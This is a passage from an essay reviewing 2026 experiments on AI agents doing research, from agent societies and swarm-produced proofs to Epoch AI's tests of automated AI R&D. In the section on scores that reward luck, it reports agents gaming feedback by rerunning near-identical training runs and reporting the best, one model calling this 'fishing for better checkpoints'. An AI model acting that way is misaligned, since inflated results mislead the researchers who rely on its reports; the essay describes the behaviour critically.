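| Training a language model (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 |

The full team came first on all four tasks, but the isolated agents beat the partly connected ones on two of them. Perhaps a shared record makes agents follow a poor lead if nobody criticises it. However, the ranking of the other setups changes so much between tasks that some of these differences may be due to chance.

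### Societies of agents

Teams of five or nine can't show what happens in a population. In November 2026, researchers from alphaXiv, MIT, Stanford and other institutions reported a much larger experiment that connected 936 agents for twelve weeks. Thirty-five human laboratories ran the agents and chose their research topics. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models, and posted them on a shared server. They also opened 229 chat rooms, exchanged about 9,500 messages and founded a journal.

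In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar human preprints. On a ten-point scale, the agents' papers scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour, but 0.39 lower for novelty and 0.30 lower for significance. The overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories were about as good as the human ones. If contact between agents or the number of agents had produced the rigour, it should have appeared in more laboratories, so the first laboratory's procedure is the more likely cause.

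AI judges that only read a text also perform poorly. In the same study, 21 versions of such a judge all failed a basic test that used papers with their words scrambled.

The gap in novelty was much bigger in a comparison of papers on continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Of the 166 human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method or a way of measuring progress, compared with 20% of the 125 agent papers. Among the human papers, 76% proposed a solution that beat the best existing one, compared with 11% of the agent papers. The agents mostly found a problem in a test they had built themselves and stopped there. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) likewise reported far fewer novel concepts from the agents.

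The human papers had an advantage here because they had all been accepted by leading conferences, which favour new methods. The agents got as much credit for negative results as for positive ones, which encourages honesty but gave them less reason to keep going until something worked. Even so, these differences probably don't explain the whole gap between 20% and 90%.

The agents also didn't build much on each other's work. When one paper cites a second, which cites a third, they form a chain, and long chains are a sign of cumulative work. According to Maier, the agents' chains were no longer than chance would produce. The agents had written 936 papers, enough for longer chains to form, even though twelve weeks is a short time for people to build a literature.

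In controlled trials within the same project, agents that could see each other's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring. The players in Lazer and Friedman's model did the same. Park's agents could also see scores, but their teams did better than isolated agents, possibly because Park instructed each agent to choose a different approach and to keep some variation after copying. Nobody has tested whether those instructions made the difference, though rerunning the games without them would be inexpensive.

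The agents were more useful to each other as critics, provided they ran the code. One agent wrote programs to test 276 criticisms by the journal's referees on the original data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned a paper's main conclusion. Referees who only read the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions.

*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes Research City, a population of about ten thousand agents that borrows its institutions from human science. A few hundred of the agents are "principal investigators", each with its own approach and appetite for risk. They belong to laboratories and apply for grants of computing power. Three AI judges score each application, one for its method, one for its value and one for its boldness. A human "mayor" announces the city's budget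 and the kind of research it will fund, but does not assign tasks to agents.

The mayor first asked for better ways to train language models. The agents became interested in "growing" a large model from a smaller trained one instead of starting from scratch, and one laboratory reported a small gain. A second laboratory objected, in effect, that the computing used to train the small model should count too. It rebuilt the experiment to include it and found that growing a model still took about 30% less computing to reach the same quality. Other laboratories tested the claim and didn't all agree, so the mayor opened another round of grants to settle it.

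The figure of ten thousand overstates how many minds were looking for ideas. Investigators submitted about 150 proposals and received a few tens of grants. Each investigator typically had around a hundred agents, which worked on a question that was already fixed. The mayor also read the laboratories' papers before writing each new call for proposals, so a person was helping to choose the direction of the research.

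Asaria and colleagues believe a central planner would have had to know in advance that the accounting was the problem. That is plausible, but they have not yet compared the city with a planner or an unorganised crowd using the same computing power. They mention one small precedent, in which 16 agents with investigators, review panels and reputations produced better and more novel findings than independent agents on the same budget. Without a similar comparison for the city, its 30% saving could be due to the institutions, the mayor or one capable model that read the earlier paper carefully.

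### Six agents in the Station

The Station is a simulated research community with far fewer members. In Chung and Du's design (*The Station*, 2025), agents choose their own projects, run experiments, write papers and read each other's, with no coordinator. In a later study, its agents worked on 12 mathematics problems and two further cases, and got new results on five.

One problem was how many equal spheres can touch a central one. Six coins fit around a seventh, but the problem gets much harder in higher dimensions. The agents found new arrangements of 604 spheres in 11 dimensions. They also improved a limit in one of Paul Erdős's problems and found an infinite family of Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. They explained why some of their constructions work, which makes those constructions easier for mathematicians to use. The researchers scheduled occasional "holidays",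 when the agents set aside their work and received random prompts.

These are real discoveries, but they don't show whether one agent with the same computing power would have broken the same records. For its next experiment, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) compared the Station with other systems. Du and Chung took the questions from three recent machine-learning papers, hid the papers' findings, turned off internet access and counted how many of the findings each system reached on its own.

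Six agents in the Station recovered 62.7% of the findings on average. OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, in which one agent delegates work to others, recovered 15.4%, and versions of AI Scientist-v2 recovered between 14.4% and 20.6%. All of them had the same amount of time for experiments.

For this test, the researchers had added regular pauses for the agents to reconsider their work and a supervisor agent that made the others stick with a project for a minimum period. When they removed both on one of the three questions, the Station's score fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. Codex had scored 6.1% on that question, so most of the Station's lead came from something other than these two additions.

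The Station's lead could be due to its agents having no coordinator, reading each other's papers, or running on a mix of three companies' models, while each rival system used one. Running six copies of one model in the Station would help to separate these explanations.

The Station did worst, at 41.9%, on the question that gave the agents the most freedom. The agents spent much of their time improving the memory of the networks they were studying and less on studying how those networks remember and forget. According to Du and Chung, they also worked a lot on directions that human researchers would find uninteresting. More agents might search those directions more thoroughly, but they wouldn't be better at choosing which directions to pursue.

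### Proofs in mathematics

Groups of agents produced some of the most important mathematics of 2026. In August, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least about 42% of them do. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis that time, but it raised the figure to more than 66%.

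Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, report that the model generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty subagents, which are agents that another agent starts and directs. Together they wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics. Human mathematicians then condensed the argument, and reviewers pointed out gaps. The final proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

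The only direction humans gave at the start was the choice of problem. Sixty subagents is not many, and companies could have run sixty copies of much weaker models years earlier. So the model's ability probably mattered more than the size of the group. It is unclear how much the subagents added, because there is no run of the same model working alone with the same number of tokens.

The second result concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow driven by a smooth outside force can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite in a finite time. The better-known version of the problem has no outside force. About ten thousand agents running an internal model found the proof in 88 hours, and checking it in Lean took another 17. Park and colleagues class this system among those whose agents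 decide for themselves how to explore and communicate.

The ten thousand agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, or 13 million each. A single agent working at the same pace would have needed about a hundred years to write as much. Using many agents clearly made the work faster, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of them contributed to the proof, or whether a few hundred would have found it in the same week.

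The agents also had earlier work to build on. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already shown how fluids can break down under a rough force. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent about a year extending that work to smooth forces, with the help of Claude and Codex. They proved that a smooth force can cause a breakdown in two related systems of equations, and posted their proofs the day before OpenAI's announcement.

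Buckmaster says that OpenAI began its run after hearing about their progress. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from what he had typed into Codex. Gusev and Bernal Neira don't try to decide who is right, but both statements could be true. The company could have known that someone was close to a solution even if its agents never saw Buckmaster's work. That knowledge alone would help a company choose which problem to use 130 billion tokens on.

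The dispute also provides the nearest thing to a comparison group. Two mathematicians with AI tools got a long way towards the same result without ten thousand agents. But they had spent far longer on it, and they had not yet published anything on the Navier–Stokes equations themselves. They were still checking their result for a version with weaker friction in the fluid.

In November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. We can't tell from the proof alone how many agents took part or whether they shared results, so we can't use it to judge what working in a group adds.

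In August, the person who gave Claude the problem had no mathematical training, and Claude got only part of the way. By November, a mathematician was involved, but Anthropic also had newer models, so we can't tell from the two attempts how much the mathematician's involvement mattered.

A smaller result from July provides better evidence of an exchange between agents. Claude found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and Park and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the key idea came out of an exchange between two agents. However, one of the two might soon have had the idea by itself.

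Gusev and Bernal Neira tried the approach with ordinary coding agents. They gave groups of agents a topic or a whole field, some papers and tools, and an instruction to make useful progress without stopping, but no scientific ideas. A fresh agent reviewed every result. Within weeks the agents had produced so many notes, drafts and proofs that the researchers expect a full review to take months. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. This is evidence that routine theoretical work now needs little human direction. It doesn't show what a group adds, because they didn't run a single agent for comparison.

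OpenAI could find out what its ten thousand agents contributed by giving the same model the same problem again, once with a hundred agents and once with ten thousand that can't communicate. An outside estimate is that the original run would have cost a paying customer several million to about ten million dollars, so repeating it would be expensive. A cheaper test would use a dozen smaller open problems, giving some to groups whose agents can communicate and others to groups whose agents can't.

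## What could take the place of outside pressure for AI researchers?

OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes equations because somebody at the company gave them the problem. They would not have lost money or gone hungry if they had failed. In human history, outside pressure could lead people to a problem, attract workers and money to it, and provide a test of the answers. AI agents don't face this kind of pressure, so they need a substitute for each of these effects.

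### Requests and budgets

So far, people have chosen most of the problems that AI works on. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reported that AI's greatest successes in mathematics had been answers to questions Erdős posed in the mid-20th century. Some of those questions were ambiguous, and according to the article, the mathematician Thomas Bloom had collected them on a website and worked out the most sensible version of each.

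A request can also set a standard. Anthropic's prompts to a model looking for weaknesses in cryptography included "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Cornish engineers did not need this instruction because a mine owner could see from his coal bill whether an improvement was worth having.

Outside pressure brings resources to a problem, and this is probably the easiest of its effects to replace. The American government needed thousands of contracts to move researchers onto wartime problems, while a company can switch its chips between problems almost at once. The amount spent can also be small. Last summer OpenAI solved ten problems on which the main result had not advanced for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each. Willison points out that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

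### Agents that could starve

The simulated societies in *TerraLingua* faced something closer to real pressure. Twenty agents started on a 50-by-50 grid with no assigned problem to solve, but they had to find food to stay alive. Each lived for at most 100 steps and could use energy to produce offspring. Agents could also leave written notes, called artefacts, for others to read, edit or destroy.

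The researchers ran the simulation five times in each of eight conditions, for up to 3,000 steps. In the main condition, food was scarce, agents saw only the current step and a short note to themselves, and the instructions gave them very little guidance. The table shows the averages for six of these conditions.

| Condition | Change from the main condition | Steps the population lasted | Artefacts per agent |
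|---|---|---|---|
| Main | None | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Long memory | Agents saw the last 20 steps | 755 | 2.8 |
| Abundance | Plenty of food, and the last 20 steps | 419 | 3.7 |
| Creative | Instructions encouraged creativity | 108 | 9.6 |
| No motivation | Instructions gave only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Inert | Agents couldn't see existing artefacts | 2,251 | 3.3 |

Agents in the creative condition wrote a lot, neglected to look for food and soon died out. Those that knew only the physical rules survived but wrote little. In another condition, making an artefact used up energy, and those populations also died out early. In the last condition, removing the agents' personality traits did not change the complexity of their artefacts.

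Agents built on each other's artefacts the most in the main condition, where the longest chain of artefacts averaged 175 links, compared with 102 under abundance. In one run, notes about first meetings led to proposals for working together, and eventually to a formal procedure for sharing energy. The researchers conclude that cumulative culture needs a population that survives, moderate pressure, a manageable mental load and artefacts that everyone can use.

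The evidence for shared artefacts is good, because the inert condition changed only the artefacts. Agents in that condition lived longest, perhaps because they had less to read, but their chains stayed short.

The evidence for scarcity is much weaker. The abundance condition also gave agents a longer memory, which shortened the populations' lives even when food was scarce. In a fairer comparison, between the two long-memory conditions, populations with plentiful food were shorter-lived but made more artefacts per agent. Populations in the main condition also had four times as long to build their chains as those with plentiful food. The longest chain grew faster under abundance, gaining a link about every four steps, compared with every ten in the main condition.

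The harm from a longer memory may be due more to the model than to culture, since all the agents ran on a fairly small model that may have coped badly with long inputs. Hunger also tested only some of what the agents wrote. An agent with a wrong map of the food might starve, but nothing tested the manifestos some agents wrote. Artefacts were only text, so no agent could invent a better tool.

### Mathematics

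An AI agent working on mathematics doesn't need an outside pressure such as hunger, because a proof checker can test its answers easily and with certainty. Mathematics is also where AI has progressed most. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the pseudonymous writer djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best year had four. Among the top 300 problems, only a fifth of AI's results were counterexamples (single cases that prove a general claim false), compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade.

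On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results from about 4,000 problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. OpenAI says a single agent produced almost every result from a single prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). So these problems didn't require many agents or an emergency, although the model had already learned from centuries of human mathematics.

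The model got no result on more than 90% of the problems. Without a reliable check, somebody might have had to read thousands of plausible arguments to find the good ones. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each success really cost about eleven times that, which is still far less than a mathematician's annual salary.

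Lean guarantees that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement matches the question mathematicians asked. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Within days OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

A checker also can't measure how much a result matters. Epoch AI relies on mathematicians' opinions to sort its open problems by significance, according to *About FrontierMath*. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) calls the rate of solving listed problems a crude measure. It also reports that in computer security, databases of known software flaws are growing considerably faster than databases of flaws that attackers have used. Many of the new finds may be real flaws that nobody would bother to exploit.

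djbinder's count partly avoids this difficulty, because mathematicians had been writing about those problems for years. But for the same reason, it can't show whether AI is any good at finding new questions.

Some mathematicians didn't want the answers, at least from OpenAI. The Association for Human Mathematics objected that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) imagines the mathematician G. H. Hardy saying the same to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who sent him pages of strange new identities. That is a good reply, since pure mathematicians have seldom waited to be asked. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, but expects some to follow once people understand the ideas, and a proof checker can't provide that understanding.

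### Scores that reward luck

The closest thing AI research has to a proof checker is a program that scores a trained model or a piece of code. Agents can do very well when the score measures exactly what people want. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI method that made a piece of AlphaFold's software run over 15% faster than the best human version. The experts who set the task thought the method's strategy was similar to the best people's, "but executed better".

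Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a new method themselves (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave 3,000 hours of chip time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to find a way of improving an already trained language model that would beat a strong existing method. It then compared their results with a technique from a recent human paper that neither agent had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

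GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol achieved 35% under a more generous assessment, but its method made training much slower and seems to have been copied from earlier work.

Both models could run experiments and see the scores, so a lack of feedback wasn't the problem. When they got stuck, they misused that feedback by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the better scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to score well.

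This works because training results vary by chance. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs of a useless method will be about 1.5 standard deviations above its average, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. A larger population of agents would find even larger flukes unless somebody retested the winners. One lucky month couldn't make a Cornish engine look good for long, because the *Reporter* published its duty again the next month.

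Newer models had probably learned about the human method in training but still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly recreating the method, while Fable 5.1 tried but gave up after several bad experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks.

This is only one task, and the human method was chosen because it had worked. Most human teams given 3,000 hours of chip time would probably not have matched it either, and it would be useful to test some of them. More chip time might also help the agents. OpenRSI, which is preparing a set of similar tests, lists one that would use nearly 21,000 hours in a single run.

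Models are also getting better at learning from feedback. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models are the first to improve substantially over ten plays of a board game. But a board game has fixed rules and a clear result. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (November 2026) reports on a test of 25 research problems where agents had to design their own experiments and measures of success. All five models fell below the target.

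### Questions only an experiment can answer

In October 2026 OpenAI, the biotechnology company PerturbAI and Scripps Research set 1,946 agents to work on data from mouse brains. Scientists had disrupted 1,947 genes linked to disease and measured the effects across about 7.7 million cells, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026). In 32 minutes, the agents analysed the results, searched the literature and proposed explanations.

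PerturbAI estimates that people working through the steps one after another would have needed several months to a year. *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, points out that nobody timed a human team for comparison. In blind tests, biologists preferred the group's explanations to a single agent's 75% of the time. This is some evidence that dividing the work helped, though experts can find a wrong explanation persuasive.

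EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) notes that the mouse-brain study doesn't show a wider gain in scientific productivity. By Amdahl's law, if analysis took a third of a project's time, doing it in half an hour would shorten the project by only about a third. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* describes the aim as finding the next experiment worth doing. Agents can therefore take over some of the work of choosing problems in biology, but testing is still limited by how fast experiments on cells and mice can run.

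Agents have started to run physical experiments as well. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a laboratory where agents studied defects in diamond, each a nitrogen atom beside a missing carbon atom. The agents themselves chose the question of how little calibration they needed to predict responses they hadn't measured. They derived theoretical results and tested the predictions on the diamond. They also assessed each other's work and could stop or redirect an investigation.

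People had to provide the laboratory, but the agents did much of the choosing and testing there. Diamond is convenient for this because it doesn't have to grow or recover between measurements. In a similar laboratory for new drugs, each result would take much longer.

Taking a measurement is also easier for AI agents than interpreting it. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) tested ten setups in 1,850 runs. The agents met 70 to 83% of the criteria for taking measurements but only 28 to 46% of those for analysing them.

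Human knowledge seems to help AI agents do research. Gomez, Bittner and colleagues (2026), in *HERA*, found that an agent measuring very cold quantum devices could do sound science when it had a knowledge base designed for the task. They also warn that the information a model receives steers its conclusions. Rha, Chotrattanapituk and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Quantum Measurement with Agentic AI*, gave their agents laboratory procedures and earlier measurements, because much of what experimenters know is hard to write down and pass on.

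AI researchers can practice faster in a simulated laboratory. In *QuOptLab* (2026), one agent proposes changes to a virtual optics experiment, and another moves the instruments and reports the measurements. If a move fails a check, the program rejects it and returns the reason. Agents can improve a known kind of experiment this way with few resources, but a simulation can't reveal physics that its programmers left out.

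### The pace of institutions

A result that passes every test still has to reach people who can use it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will determine how quickly it affects society. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. They want researchers to ask how testing could become faster.

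*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, argues that adoption lags decades behind invention when safety is at stake. Markets can also be slow to adopt inventions that work. The spinning jenny worked well in France, but hardly anyone there bought one.

That argument is more about using inventions than making them. Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks whose results are easy to check and on open-ended ones. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents two case studies as early evidence, and expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced.

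Their argument is weakest for research inside the AI companies. A company doesn't need patients, customers or a regulator's approval to run an experiment on its own chips, so its models could improve enormously before hospitals or universities had changed. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) argues that AI already automates a major part of AI research and development. He cites METR's estimates of the longest tasks that models can complete about half the time. In 2022 these were tasks that take a skilled person about 30 seconds, and in 2026 they were tasks that take about 12 hours. AI has also solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, and mathematical institutions didn't have to change first.

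This reply is strong on what could happen but weaker on when. Most of METR's tasks have clear criteria for success, so they are on the easier side of the chasm. The newest models still fall short on less tidy work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. If agents began to match human inventions in tests like Epoch AI's, slow institutions would still delay new medicines but would do little to slow AI research.
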